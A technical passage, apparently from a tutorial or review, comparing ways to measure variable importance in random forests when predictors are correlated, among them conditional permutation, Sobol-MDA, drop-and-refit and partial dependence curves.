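Studies of correlated predictors have reported both higher and lower importance scores, partly because they hold different things constant. Hooker and Mentch kept the coefficients fixed and raised the correlation. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, instead fixed each predictor's association with the response. For p predictors with variance 1, where every pair has correlation c and each predictor has covariance τ with the response, they proved that in a linear model with normally distributed data

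importance = 2 × (τ / (1 − c + p·c))².

The fraction in brackets is the predictor's coefficient. If several correlated predictors each have the same overall association with the response, they owe part of it to one another, so each coefficient must be smaller. With τ = 0.3, the formula gives these scores:

| Correlation c | 2 predictors | 5 predictors | 10 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
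| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The formula describes the true function, but when Gregorutti and colleagues trained forests of 1,000 trees, the average scores followed the formula closely for groups of up to 62 predictors.

In the running example, X1 has a covariance of 1.9 with f. Dividing this by 1 + 0.9 recovers X1's coefficient of 1, and its importance is 2. If X1 and X2 each had a covariance of 1 with the response instead, their coefficients would be only 0.53 and their importance 0.55, barely above X3's 0.5.

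Masking can therefore reverse a ranking. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated two predictors that had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and an association of 0.7 with the response, along with four independent predictors with an association of 0.6 and several irrelevant ones. The formula gives each of the correlated predictors a score of 0.27 and each of the four independent predictors 0.72. The forest's scores also ranked the pair below those four. Removing one of the pair raised the other's theoretical score to 0.98, the highest of any predictor, because no remaining predictor could substitute for it. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the scores after every removal when discarding predictors one at a time.

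A negative correlation raises the scores. With τ = 0.4, two independent predictors score 0.32 each, but at a correlation of −0.5 they score 1.28 each. When two predictors push the response in the same direction but tend to move in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel, so each needs a larger coefficient to reach the same overall association with the response.

The way trees choose their cuts also matters. To study this, Strobl, Boulesteix, Kneib and colleagues (2008) designed a simulation with twelve predictors in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) ran it again with 2,000 rows and 5,000 trees per forest in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. X1 to X4 had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight predictors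 were independent. Of these, X5, X6 and X7 had coefficients of −5, −5 and −2, and the rest had no influence.

A tree chooses its first cut by comparing the predictors one at a time. X4 has a coefficient of zero, but a one-unit rise in X4 goes with an average rise of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8 in the response. The same rise in X5, which does influence the response, goes with an average fall of only 5. The correlation with the response is 0.78 for X4 and −0.36 for X5. In both studies, trees with several candidates to choose from therefore picked the correlated predictors most often for the first cut. Strobl and colleagues compare this to the finding that hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but only because they treat more severe cases. The link disappears among patients who are equally ill.

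The advantage shrinks further down the tree. Once a tree has cut on X1, X4 adds little. Nicodemus and colleagues found that, across all cuts, the forests used X5 and X6 slightly more often than the correlated predictors, which compete for the same cuts. The importance scores fell between the coefficients from twelve separate regressions with one predictor each and those from a single regression with all twelve.

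The number of candidate predictors per cut shifts the scores between these extremes. With one candidate, the tree often cuts on X4 because X1, X2 and X3 are unavailable, so X4's score is high. With eight, at least one of them is usually available too and may be chosen instead. Both studies found that the scores of X3 and X4 fell as the number of candidates rose. However, Nicodemus and colleagues warn that a high number can also inflate the scores of correlated predictors, and they advise trying several values.

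Strobl and colleagues (2008) give a further reason for inflation. Because shuffling X1 also breaks its link with the other predictors, in their view a positive score may reflect that link instead of one with the response. That is true only if the forest uses X1. If its predictions did not depend on X1 at all, shuffling would change nothing, however strong the correlation. The simulations of Nicodemus and colleagues support this. When they set all twelve coefficients to zero and kept the correlations, the scores of the correlated predictors were only about 0.014 too high. Correlation by itself thus creates almost no importance, but it can spread the importance of one predictor to its neighbours. (Scores divided by their standard deviation were again the exception and showed a clear bias even in this case.)

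Nicodemus and colleagues doubt that this spreading is always a "bias". In a genetic study, markers close together on a chromosome are correlated, and a cluster of high scores can point to the region that contains the causal variant. The same cluster is unhelpful in a small study that aims to separate true influences from proxies.

### Checking for dependence

A matrix of pairwise correlations is the quickest check. There is no agreed threshold, but Strobl and colleagues (2008) treated predictors as related when their correlation was 0.2 or more. For tables that mix numbers and categories, they suggest using p-values from tests of association, which can be compared across variable types. In large tables, these tests will also detect dependence too weak to matter.

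Zhou and colleagues compute the correlations within each class of the response. In the Seeds data, compactness is then correlated with area and kernel width, and the asymmetry coefficient is not correlated with any other predictor. The asymmetry coefficient's score also stayed the same under their corrections. Within-class correlations leave out the dependence that arises when two predictors both differ between classes. Shuffling breaks that dependence too, so the ordinary correlation matrix, computed over all classes together, is the better guide to extrapolation.

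Neither matrix shows when several predictors jointly determine another. Suppose a table contains each household's total spending and its spending in ten categories, which vary independently and with equal variance. The total has a correlation of only 0.32 with each category, yet the ten categories together determine it exactly. Shuffling the total would produce households whose category spending does not sum to their total.

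A better check is to predict each predictor from all the others, for example with another forest, and look at the out-of-bag R², which measures how well the other predictors determine it. Borgonovo and colleagues use such regressions to generate plausible replacement values. In the running example, the best possible R² is 0.81 for X1 and X2 and zero for X3. At 0.81, most shuffled values will not fit the other values in their rows. Using forests for this check requires training one additional forest per predictor.

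Even this check can miss dependence between predictors. Analysts often record wind direction as two columns, its sine and its cosine. If all directions are equally common, the two are uncorrelated, and no model can predict one from the other with an R² above zero. For example, when the cosine is 0.6, the sine is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, so its mean is zero. But every real pair of values lies on a circle, and shuffling one column moves most pairs off it, creating combinations that no wind direction can produce.

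### The TRIP test

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, measure the extrapolation directly instead of modelling the dependence. Their test checks how far a shuffled row is from the training rows that determine its prediction.

1. Add a baseline column of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the table and train the forest. This column is independent of all the predictors.
2. Shuffle predictor j and send the altered rows down every tree. For each row, compute the average distance to the training rows in the leaves where it ends up.
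3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column instead.
4. Subtract each row's baseline distance from its distance for predictor j, and average the differences.
5. Swap the two distances at random within rows, many times over, and recompute the average difference each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than the real one.

The baseline is necessary because a row is always some distance from the training rows in its leaf, even without shuffling. If predictor j is independent of the others, shuffling it should not increase that distance more than shuffling the random column does. A very small p-value indicates that the shuffled rows land in leaves whose training rows are unusually far away.

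Foote and Krizanc ran four simulations with 500 rows and eight predictors. In the first, two predictors had a correlation of 0.75 and the other six were independent. The p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent predictors were well above 0.5. The second simulation used a sine and a cosine as the dependent pair, and the test detected their dependence even though their correlation was zero.

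In the third simulation, all eight predictors had the same coefficient. Six formed two correlated groups of three, and the other two were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent two last, while conditional permutation importance, which draws new values consistent with the rest of the row, ranked them first. The test flagged only the six correlated predictors. In the last simulation, one group had a correlation of only 0.25. The middle half of its p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.75, and its importance scores were barely inflated.

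The authors also tried the test on 178 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements. The p-values were lowest for proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol, the predictors with the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance.

Foote and Krizanc use this gap between ordinary and conditional importance to measure how unreliable the ordinary score is, which makes the test look more decisive than it is. Part of the gap would remain even if the forest were perfect, because the two scores measure different things. In their first simulation, a model that reproduced the true function exactly would give each correlated predictor an ordinary importance of 2 and a conditional importance of 0.875. A low p-value therefore shows that the forest is extrapolating, but not that its extrapolated predictions are wrong or that the ranking would change without them. Foote and Krizanc themselves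 advise against a fixed threshold of 0.05. When several predictors have similar scores, even mild extrapolation could change their order.

The test also fails when there are many predictors, because in high dimensions all distances become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of dependent predictors rose steadily as the number of predictors grew from 10 to 250, and no distance measure the authors tried prevented this. They suggest first condensing the table with sparse principal component analysis, which replaces the predictors with a few weighted combinations, each built from only some of the original columns.

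This worked on simulated data with 150 predictors in six groups. In a prostate cancer data set, 630 genes were reduced to seven components. The three components with the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance also had the lowest p-values, but with only 34 test rows, the differences were not conclusive. The importance scores also apply to combinations of genes, so they cannot rank the individual genes within a combination.

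## Importance scores that allow for correlation

Ordinary permutation gives a row a new value of X1 regardless of its X2, so the forest has to extrapolate. An analyst can avoid this by drawing new values of X1 that fit the rest of the row, or by comparing the forest with one trained without X1. With either approach, the score instead measures what a predictor adds to the others, so a predictor with a close substitute scores low even if the forest is perfect.

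### Shuffling within bins

Conditional permutation importance is the rise in error when the new values of a predictor come from its conditional distribution. With a few categorical predictors this is easy. To score income, for example, the analyst shuffles it only among people with the same region and education. Continuous predictors rarely match exactly, so similar rows have to share a bin. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl and colleagues took the bins from the forest itself. To score predictor j, they do the following for every tree:

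1. Take the predictors whose correlation with j is at least 0.2, and collect all the tree's cut points on them.
2. Extend each cut across the whole space, which gives a grid. (In the tree itself, a cut applies only within its own branch.)
3. Shuffle the values of j among the out-of-bag observations in each cell of the grid.
4. Record how much the tree's error rises.

The average rise over all trees is the score.

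In the running example, X1 has a variance of 0.19 once X2 is fixed. The squared difference between two independent draws from that conditional distribution averages 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, so X1 and X2 each score 0.38. X3 is independent of both, so it keeps its score of 0.5 and now ranks above X1, although f responds twice as strongly to X1. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for linear models, the score is twice the squared coefficient times the variance that remains when the other predictors are fixed. Some definitions, including the one in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), halve the score, which would give 0.19 for X1, 0.19 for X2 and 0.25 for X3.

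Conditional permutation is good at distinguishing a true influence from a proxy. In the masking example, only X1 influences y, but the forest in effect computes 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. Ordinary permutation gave scores of 0.55 for X1 and 0.45 for X2, while exact conditional permutation gives 0.19 and 0. X2 scores 0 even though the forest uses it, because a new value of X2 that fits the row's X1 predicts y just as well as the real one did, so the error doesn't rise.

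Bins achieve this only roughly. Strobl and colleagues tested their method on the twelve-predictor simulation in which X1 to X4 have correlations of 0.9 with one another. The scores of X3 and X4, which have coefficients of 2 and 0, fell a good deal but were still too high. X1 and X2 scored almost the same as X5 and X6, which are independent and have coefficients of the same size. They count this as a success because the scores now follow the coefficients, but exact conditioning would not produce that pattern. Because X1 has a correlation of 0.9 with three other predictors, its conditional variance is only 0.13, so a perfect forest should give it about an eighth of X5's score. The bins were probably so wide that much of the correlation remained within them.

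The choice of permutation method also changed how predictors ranked on real data. The team used 104 chemical properties to predict whether each of 310 short amino acid sequences would bind. Under ordinary permutation, two properties at the eighth position of the sequence ranked 8th and 9th, and a polarity measure at the third position ranked 11th. Under conditional permutation, the polarity measure rose to 7th, ahead of both. The two eighth-position properties are correlated with influential predictors, while the polarity measure is correlated only with unimportant ones.

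### The revised version and its threshold

*Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) describes several faults in the R package party, which implements this method. The package chose the predictors to condition on by testing each pair for association. For two continuous predictors, the test could detect only linear association, so it missed the link between a predictor and its own square. In large tables, it picked up associations too weak to matter. The scores also varied more than they should from one simulated table to the next.

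The replacement package, permimp, chooses the predictors to condition on separately for each tree. It first turns every predictor into categories at the tree's own cut points, so that a predictor with two cuts has three categories. This keeps all the information the tree uses. It then runs a chi-square test, which detects association of any shape, on each pair of predictors. When permuting one predictor, it conditions on the others for which one minus the p-value exceeds a threshold. On the amino acid data, the new code was on average more than ten times faster than the old, though conditional permutation is still slower than ordinary permutation. permimp works with forests from party and randomForest but cannot handle missing values.

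The old default threshold was 0.2 and the new one is 0.95. For two unrelated predictors, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the software would condition on an unrelated predictor about 80% of the time at 0.2 and about 5% of the time at 0.95. A threshold of 1 turns conditioning off and gives the ordinary score. In the simulations, lowering the threshold from 1 to about 0.8 changed the pattern of scores among correlated predictors, and lowering it further only shrank all the scores. Debeer and Strobl advise against values under 0.8, and suggest values closer to 1 for large tables, where the test can detect weaker associations even at a high threshold. They also recommend computing the scores at several thresholds, because the change in pattern can be more informative than any single set of scores.

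No grid works well with many related predictors. Five predictors with three cuts each produce 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, while a forest trained on 1,000 rows has about 370 out-of-bag observations per tree. Most of these observations would be alone in their cell with nothing to swap with, so every predictor's score would fall towards zero. Wider cells avoid that, but Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that shuffling within them can again require substantial extrapolation.

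### Shuffling residuals, and knockoffs

A regression can replace the bins. The analyst predicts X1 from the other predictors, shuffles the residuals across rows, and adds them back to the predicted values. In the running example, the regression predicts X1 as 0.9·X2. A row with X1 = 2.3 and X2 = 2 has a predicted value of 1.8 and a residual of 0.5. If the shuffle gives it a residual of −0.3 from another row, its new X1 is 1.5, which is an ordinary value for a row with X2 = 2.

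Shuffling residuals works less well when the predictors have hard limits. Borgonovo and colleagues simulated two predictors, both uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Near the upper corner, the regression's predicted value is close to 1, and adding a positive residual can push it above 1. They avoid this by first converting each predictor to normal scores, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. They run the regression and shuffle the residuals on this scale, then convert each result back to the value at the same percentile of the original column, which keeps every new value within the observed range.

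They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the predictors have a *Gaussian copula*, which means that they are jointly normal after the conversion. Many tables don't meet this condition, such as one that contains the sine and cosine of wind direction. Neither helps to predict the other, even after conversion to normal scores, so the residual is the whole column and shuffling residuals is the same as ordinary permutation.

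*Knockoffs* are synthetic copies of all the predictors, generated without using the response. Statisticians designed them to select predictors while controlling the rate of false discoveries. Swapping any predictor with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of the predictors and knockoffs unchanged, so a row in which X1's knockoff replaces X1 still looks like a real row. X1's importance score is the rise in error after this replacement. Borgonovo and colleagues generate the knockoffs on the normal-score scale as well, and the same condition applies. Constructing knockoffs is harder than drawing one column at a time because all the copies must meet the swapping requirement together. Bénard and colleagues object more generally to methods that need conditional distributions, since these are unknown and hard to estimate from a limited sample.

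### Results on simulated data and Boston houses

Borgonovo and colleagues tested both methods on the ten-predictor simulation, in which X1 to X5 have coefficients of 1 and only X1 and X2 are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, X1 and X2 each have a true conditional score of 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they are independent. They therefore rank below X7, which has half their coefficient but a score of 0.044.

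The team averaged the results of 50 replications. For the linear regression and the neural network, the scores from residual shuffling nearly matched the true values, and those from knockoffs were close. The forest's scores varied more around the true values with either method. This is not surprising, because using realistic rows prevents only extrapolation, and the forest had also fitted the linear function less accurately than the other two models.

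On the Boston housing data, residual shuffling cut the zoning variable's score in the linear regression with interactions from about 220 to 0.72, and the crime rate's score from about 95 to 0.65. The property tax rate and access to main roads then ranked highest. Knockoffs corrected less and left the zoning variable at 54.

Extrapolation affected the neural network less than the regression but more than the forest. The network's score for road access was about four times as high under ordinary permutation as under residual shuffling. The forest's leading predictors were the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms. Although the forest was least affected, it had the lowest R² of the three on test data, at 0.80, and the regression had the highest, at 0.92. Accuracy on real rows therefore does not show how a model will behave on rows that shuffling creates.

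### Training a new forest

Drop-and-refit importance needs no artificial rows. The analyst removes a predictor from the table, trains a new forest, and measures the rise in error on held-out or out-of-bag data. Without X1 in the running example, the best prediction is 1.9·X2 + 0.5·X3, because X2 also supplies 90% of what X1 would have contributed. The only loss is the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict, so X1 scores 0.19, as does X2. No other predictor can replace X3, which scores 0.5² = 0.25. These scores are half the conditional ones because the new forest predicts without the removed predictor, whereas shuffling gives the old forest wrong values that it still relies on.

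The method measures how accurate a forest could be without the predictor, so an auditor learns little from it about a particular forest already in use. It also takes a lot of computation. A table with 200 predictors requires 200 additional forests, and each forest takes longer to train when there are more predictors. Bénard and colleagues estimate that the total computation grows roughly with the square of the number of predictors. The scores are also noisy, because two forests trained on the same table with different random seeds differ slightly in error. If that difference is as large as the scores, the analyst needs to train several forests per predictor and average the results.

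To compute permute-and-relearn importance, the analyst shuffles the predictor in the training table instead of deleting it, trains a new forest on the altered table, and compares the errors. With enough data the new forest learns to ignore the shuffled column, so the scores in the running example are again 0.19, 0.19 and 0.25. Hooker and Mentch prefer this version for statistical comparisons because both forests have the same number of predictors. They also tried replacing the column with values drawn from its conditional distribution before retraining. In their simulation all these methods, including conditional permutation, produced the same order of importance up to random variation, and all gave X1 and X2 lower importance when the two were correlated.

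Removing predictors is better than shuffling them when scoring several at once by retraining. Zhou and colleagues found that removing or shuffling a single predictor before training gave almost identical test accuracy. On one data set, however, shuffling three or more predictors lowered accuracy clearly more than removing them did. With several shuffled columns in the table, some splits have only noise columns as candidates.

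Hooker and Mentch used permute-and-relearn in their comparison on bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high without retraining but fell below the year with it, while many of the other predictors had similar ranks under both methods. The season and the time of year carry much of the same information as temperature, so a retrained forest can probably make up for its loss, but no other column shows whether a day was in the first or the second year of the records. The low rank of temperature means that the other predictors can predict rentals nearly as well without it, even if the weather affects how much people cycle.

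### Sobol-MDA

Bénard and colleagues designed Sobol-MDA to get the result of drop-and-refit without training new forests. (MDA stands for "mean decrease accuracy", another name for permutation importance.) Sobol-MDA keeps the existing trees but disables their splits on the predictor in question.

1. Send the training rows and the out-of-bag observations down the tree. At a cut on predictor j, send each row down both branches.
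2. Each row now ends in a set of leaves instead of one. For each out-of-bag observation, find the training rows that ended in exactly the same set.
3. Use the mean response of those training rows as the tree's new prediction.
4. Average the new predictions over the trees, take the rise in out-of-bag error, and divide it by the variance of the response.

A tree might first split at X1 = 0, then split the left branch at X2 = 0.5 into leaves A and B and the right branch at X2 = −0.5 into leaves C and D. If the split on X1 is disabled, each row goes down both branches. Rows with X2 below −0.5 reach leaves A and C, rows between −0.5 and 0.5 reach A and D, and rows above 0.5 reach B and D. The tree then predicts the mean response in each of these three bands of X2. This doesn't change any row's values, so it doesn't extrapolate to impossible combinations of predictor values.

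The score estimates the total Sobol index, the share of the response's variance that can no longer be explained without the predictor. With noise of variance 1, the response in the running example has a variance of 5.05, so the scores should approach 0.19/5.05 = 0.038 for X1 and X2 and 0.25/5.05 = 0.050 for X3. The computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of rows and does not depend on the number of predictors.

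Bénard and colleagues tried it on 3,000 rows generated from a function that equals 1.5·X1·X2 when X3 is positive and X4·X5 when X3 is negative. The correlation was 0.9 between X1 and X2 and 0.6 between X4 and X5.

| Predictor | True total Sobol index | Sobol-MDA | Refitting | Breiman-Cutler permutation (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| X4, X5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09–0.10 |
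| X1, X2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Sobol-MDA and refitting got the order right. Permutation importance put X1 and X2 well above X4 and X5.

A harder test had 1,000 rows and 200 predictors in five groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 within each group. Only one predictor per group affected the response. Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant predictors in the top five in 90% of runs, Ishwaran-Kogalur permutation in 33%, and Breiman-Cutler permutation and refitting in none. The team used a version of refitting that splits the data several times, and they attribute its noisy scores to the splitting. Refitting might have done better with a plain comparison of out-of-bag errors.

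They also removed predictors one at a time from two real data sets, on HIV and on ozone, each time dropping the one with the lowest score. Forests trained on the remaining predictors were more accurate when the scores came from Sobol-MDA than when they came from permutation or refitting.

The proof that Sobol-MDA converges to the total Sobol index requires trees with very few leaves, because disabling a predictor's cuts can turn t leaves into as many as 2ᵗ cells, and each cell needs enough training rows for a reliable mean. If an observation lands in an empty cell, the algorithm uses the larger cell one level up the tree. Fully grown trees have far more leaves than the proof allows, so the good results in these tests are the better reason to trust the method. Sobol-MDA also needs access to the trees' internal structure, and the original implementation is a modified version of ranger.

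### Scoring correlated predictors as a group

An analyst can measure the joint importance of X1 and X2 by shuffling them together. Each row receives both values from one other row, so the pair stays realistic. In the running example, the prediction changes by (X1′ + X2′) − (X1 + X2). The sum X1 + X2 has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so the average squared change is twice that, 7.6. X3 scores 0.5 by the same method. Deleting X1 and X2 and retraining gives the pair a score of 3.8, while deleting X3 and retraining gives it a score of 0.25.

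The pair's score of 7.6 can't be worked out from the individual scores. The two ordinary scores add up to 4 and the two conditional scores to 0.76. If the correlation were −0.9 instead, each ordinary score would still be 2, but the two effects would mostly cancel in real rows. Their sum would have a variance of only 0.2, and the pair would score 0.4. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable way they know to check how correlated predictors share importance is to remove or shuffle pairs jointly and then retrain the model.

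A group score cannot rank the members of the group, and it depends on which predictors the analyst groups together. Groups based on the subject matter, such as all the columns from one laboratory test or all the readings of one sensor, are easiest to defend. Shuffling a group also breaks any link between it and the remaining predictors. If X3 were correlated with X1 and X2, shuffling the pair would again create unrealistic rows, and retraining would be safer.

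### Removing the companions first

Zhou and colleagues score each predictor as if the predictors correlated with it did not exist. They identify those correlated predictors from correlations within the classes of the response. They then train one forest without the correlated predictors and another that also leaves out the predictor being scored. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two, so each predictor requires two new forests. A second version groups all the predictors by *spectral clustering*, which splits a network of similarities where its links are weakest. It then scores each predictor after removing the rest of its group. Members of a group can share the forest trained without the whole group.

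In the wheat kernel data, the first version substantially raised the scores of area, perimeter and groove length. The clustering version left the score of groove length unchanged because it grouped groove length with kernel length but not with area and perimeter, which could still mask it. In the liver data, the score of alkaline phosphatase rose from near zero to a high value in one version and stayed near zero in the other. The authors again prefer the high score based on medical knowledge, and an analyst without that knowledge could not choose between the two.

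They acknowledge that the method slightly overestimates importance, since removing the companions also removes information that the predictor itself does not carry, but they expect the error to be negligible if the remaining predictors are still accurate. In the running example, the error is large. With X2 gone, a forest with X1 and X3 learns a slope of 1.9 for X1, because X1 now also stands in for X2. Removing X1 as well raises the squared error by 1.9² = 3.61, whereas the increase would be 1 if X1 had kept its own slope of 1. The problem is worse for a predictor that has no influence of its own. If y = X1 + noise and X2 has no influence but a correlation of 0.9 with X1, the method gives X1 a score of 1 and X2 a score of 0.81. The scores show whether a predictor would be useful if its companions were unavailable, which is a reasonable question when measurements are costly, but they cannot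 show which predictor in a group the response depends on.

### Is a low score for a redundant predictor wrong?

The methods give very different results for the same known function:

| Method | X1 (and X2) | X3 | Work beyond ordinary permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2 | 0.5 | none |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0.5 | bins or a regression for each predictor |
| Drop-and-refit, permute-and-relearn | 0.19 | 0.25 | one new forest per predictor |
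| Sobol-MDA, times the variance of the response | 0.19 | 0.25 | a second pass through altered trees |
| Companions removed first | 3.61 | 0.25 | two new forests per predictor |

Since the function is known exactly, none of these differences comes from a badly fitted forest. The disagreement is over what importance should mean.

Hooker and Mentch call the drop from 2 to 0.38 a "compensation effect" and accept it as expected, because X1 contributes little of its own if X2 can provide most of the same information. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) describes the same behaviour in drop-and-refit scores, which are low for a predictor with good substitutes regardless of how strongly the original model used it.

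Zhu and Apley consider this underestimation "just as concerning" as extrapolation. They use the same kind of function as the running example, where the conditional variance of X1 is 1 minus the squared correlation. As the correlation approaches 1, the scores of X1 and X2 fall to zero and any independent predictor will overtake them. In the running example, X3 passes X1 once the correlation exceeds 0.87. At 0.99, an independent predictor with a coefficient of only 0.15 would pass X1. A reader of such a ranking could conclude that the two strongest influences on f hardly matter.

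They argue mainly that a correlation in the training data may not last. Suppose temperature and pressure have always risen together in a factory, and an engineer now installs separate controls. One more degree still changes the prediction by the same amount, and the engineer needs to know that amount, but a conditional score close to zero could lead the engineer to leave the temperature alone. Using the forest this way also assumes that it has captured a causal effect. They also object to refitting, because the result depends on how the analyst trains the additional models and no longer describes the original model. To avoid both problems, they propose scores built from accumulated local effects.

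Bénard and colleagues choose an importance score according to its purpose. If two influential predictors are strongly correlated, someone who wants a small set of predictors that gives high accuracy should discard one of them, and the total Sobol index is the right score for this. Someone who wants to rank all the influential predictors for discussion with experts should keep both, since they may be physically different quantities. For this ranking, Bénard and colleagues suggest Shapley effects, which divide shared contributions among the predictors. They also consider ordinary permutation importance quite relevant here, as long as the function has no interactions.

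Debeer and Strobl also think the choice depends on the research question, and illustrate this with a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. If doctors can use only one test, the company should choose the one that predicts the disease best by itself. If doctors already use an established test, the company should choose the one that adds most to it, even if that test is weaker on its own.

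This seems the right way to settle the dispute. X1's score of 0.19 correctly measures how much the squared error rises when that column alone is removed, and it misleads only when someone reads it as the strength of X1's effect. Even for choosing columns to delete, the score holds for only one deletion at a time. X1 and X2 both score below X3, so an analyst who wanted to keep a single predictor might delete them both, which would raise the squared error by 3.8. Deleting only X1 raises it by 0.19, but X2's drop-and-refit score then rises from 0.19 to 3.61.

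## Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence (PD) curve shows how the average prediction changes with one predictor, which an importance score does not show. Each point on the curve is the average prediction after setting that predictor to a given value in every row. The method comes from Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001), which is better known for introducing gradient boosting.

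### Computing the curve

For one predictor, the definition is

PD(x) = average of f(x, all other predictors),

where the average runs over the combinations of values that the other predictors take in the population. An analyst has only a table, so the rows of the table stand in for the population.

1. Choose a grid of values for the predictor.
2. Write the first grid value into that predictor's column in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
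3. Feed the altered table to the forest and average the predictions.
4. Do the same for every other grid value and join the averages with a line.

For job tenure, this means setting every worker's tenure to five years, averaging the predicted wages, and then repeating the calculation with six years. Each row keeps its own values in the other columns, which preserves the relationships among those columns but removes their relationship to tenure.

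By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* uses 100 grid points between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out the extremes, where rows are scarce. With 10,000 rows, this takes a million predictions per predictor. Placing the grid points at quantiles instead of at even intervals keeps most of them out of long gaps in the data.

PD does not use the responses, so computing it on training rows is less of a problem than it is for permutation importance, which needs rows that the forest has not seen. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared curves computed on training rows, on a validation set and by cross-validation. The bias from using training rows was negligible, even for overfitted models, and a smaller validation set usually gave noisier curves. They tested boosted trees and spline models, not forests.

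### What PD recovers

Suppose the function is a sum, f = g(x) + h(others), where x is the predictor of interest. Averaging over the rows leaves g(x) unchanged and turns h into a constant, so the PD curve has exactly the shape of g. Apley and Zhu (2016) call this additive recovery in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*.

In the running example, f = X1 + X2 + 0.5·X3, and all three predictors have mean zero. The PD of X1 at x is therefore x + 0 + 0.5 × 0 = x, a line with slope 1. The correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2 doesn't affect this slope, because PD leaves out the change in X2 that tends to accompany a change in X1.

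### A shortcut for trees

Overwriting rows is slow, so some software computes partial dependence directly from the trees. scikit-learn's *Partial dependence plots* describes a "recursion" option for certain tree-based models that sends only the grid value down each tree. At a split on the predictor of interest, the algorithm follows the branch that fits the grid value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training rows that entered it. The tree's contribution is the weighted average of the values in the leaves the algorithm reaches. Friedman proposed this method, and according to *Partial Dependence Trees*, the R packages gbm and pdp offer it too.

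With correlated predictors, the shortcut can give a different result from plain PD. Suppose a tree splits first at X1 = 0 and then, on both sides, at X2 = 0. It predicts −2 when both predictors are negative, 2 when both are positive, and 0 otherwise. Half of all rows have a negative X2, so the plain PD at X1 = −1 is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −1. The shortcut uses only the left branch and weights its two predictions by the proportions of rows there. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, about 86% of the rows with a negative X1 also have a negative X2, so the shortcut gives 0.86 × (−2) + 0.14 × 0 = −1.72. At X1 = 1, plain PD gives 1 and the shortcut gives 1.72. The shortcut's values are further from zero because they include part of the effect of X2.

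A tree that cut on X2 first could make the same predictions, but the shortcut would then agree with plain PD. The shortcut's result therefore depends on the order of the cuts, even when the order doesn't change the predictions. More data does not help. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* for a SHAP algorithm that uses the same weights. They also fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark data sets and decomposed each model into main effects and interactions. In 33 of the data sets, the shortcut's estimates of the size of leading components were off by more than 30%.

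Their own algorithm, FastPD, computes the plain estimate exactly. For each leaf, it stores which rows would reach it if the tree ignored its splits on the chosen predictors. The PD at a grid value is then the sum of the predictions of the leaves that fit this value, each weighted by the leaf's share of the rows. On 8,000 rows with seven predictors and 20 shallow trees, FastPD computed the PD of every combination of predictors in 1.3 seconds, while overwriting rows took almost four hours.

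In the worst case, the computation FastPD needs doubles with each extra level of depth, and Liu and colleagues tested it on trees at most seven levels deep. Fully grown forest trees are usually much deeper. For an ordinary forest, overwriting a random subset of the rows is probably more practical. With 100 rows, the number of data sets with errors above 30% fell to nine. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a curve from 100 rows closely matches one from 200.

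### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give an example in which a PD curve is flat although the predictor matters a great deal:

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2 if x3 is at least 0,

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 otherwise.

The simulation adds noise and draws all three predictors uniformly between −1 and 1, so x3 is equally likely to be positive or negative. For each unit of x2, y rises by 5 when x3 is positive and falls by 5 when x3 is negative. The PD of x2 therefore has slope 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0. If x3 were positive in 70% of the rows, the slope would be 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2, which is not the slope in any row.

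An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how one row's prediction changes as a single predictor varies. The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves at each grid value, so computing the PD curve this way already produces the predictions needed to plot them. The tree shortcut produces only averages, so it cannot supply ICE curves. For a boosted model trained on 1,000 rows of this example, the ICE curves of x2 form an X around the flat PD curve.

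The shapes of ICE curves are hard to compare when the curves start at very different heights. Centred ICE curves solve this by subtracting from each curve its value at a reference point, usually the lowest or highest value of the predictor. If the predictor has no interactions, all the centred curves coincide. In the running example, the ICE curve of X1 is x + 1 for a row with X2 = 1 and X3 = 0, and x − 1 for a row with X2 = −1 and X3 = 0. Centred at −2, both become x + 2.

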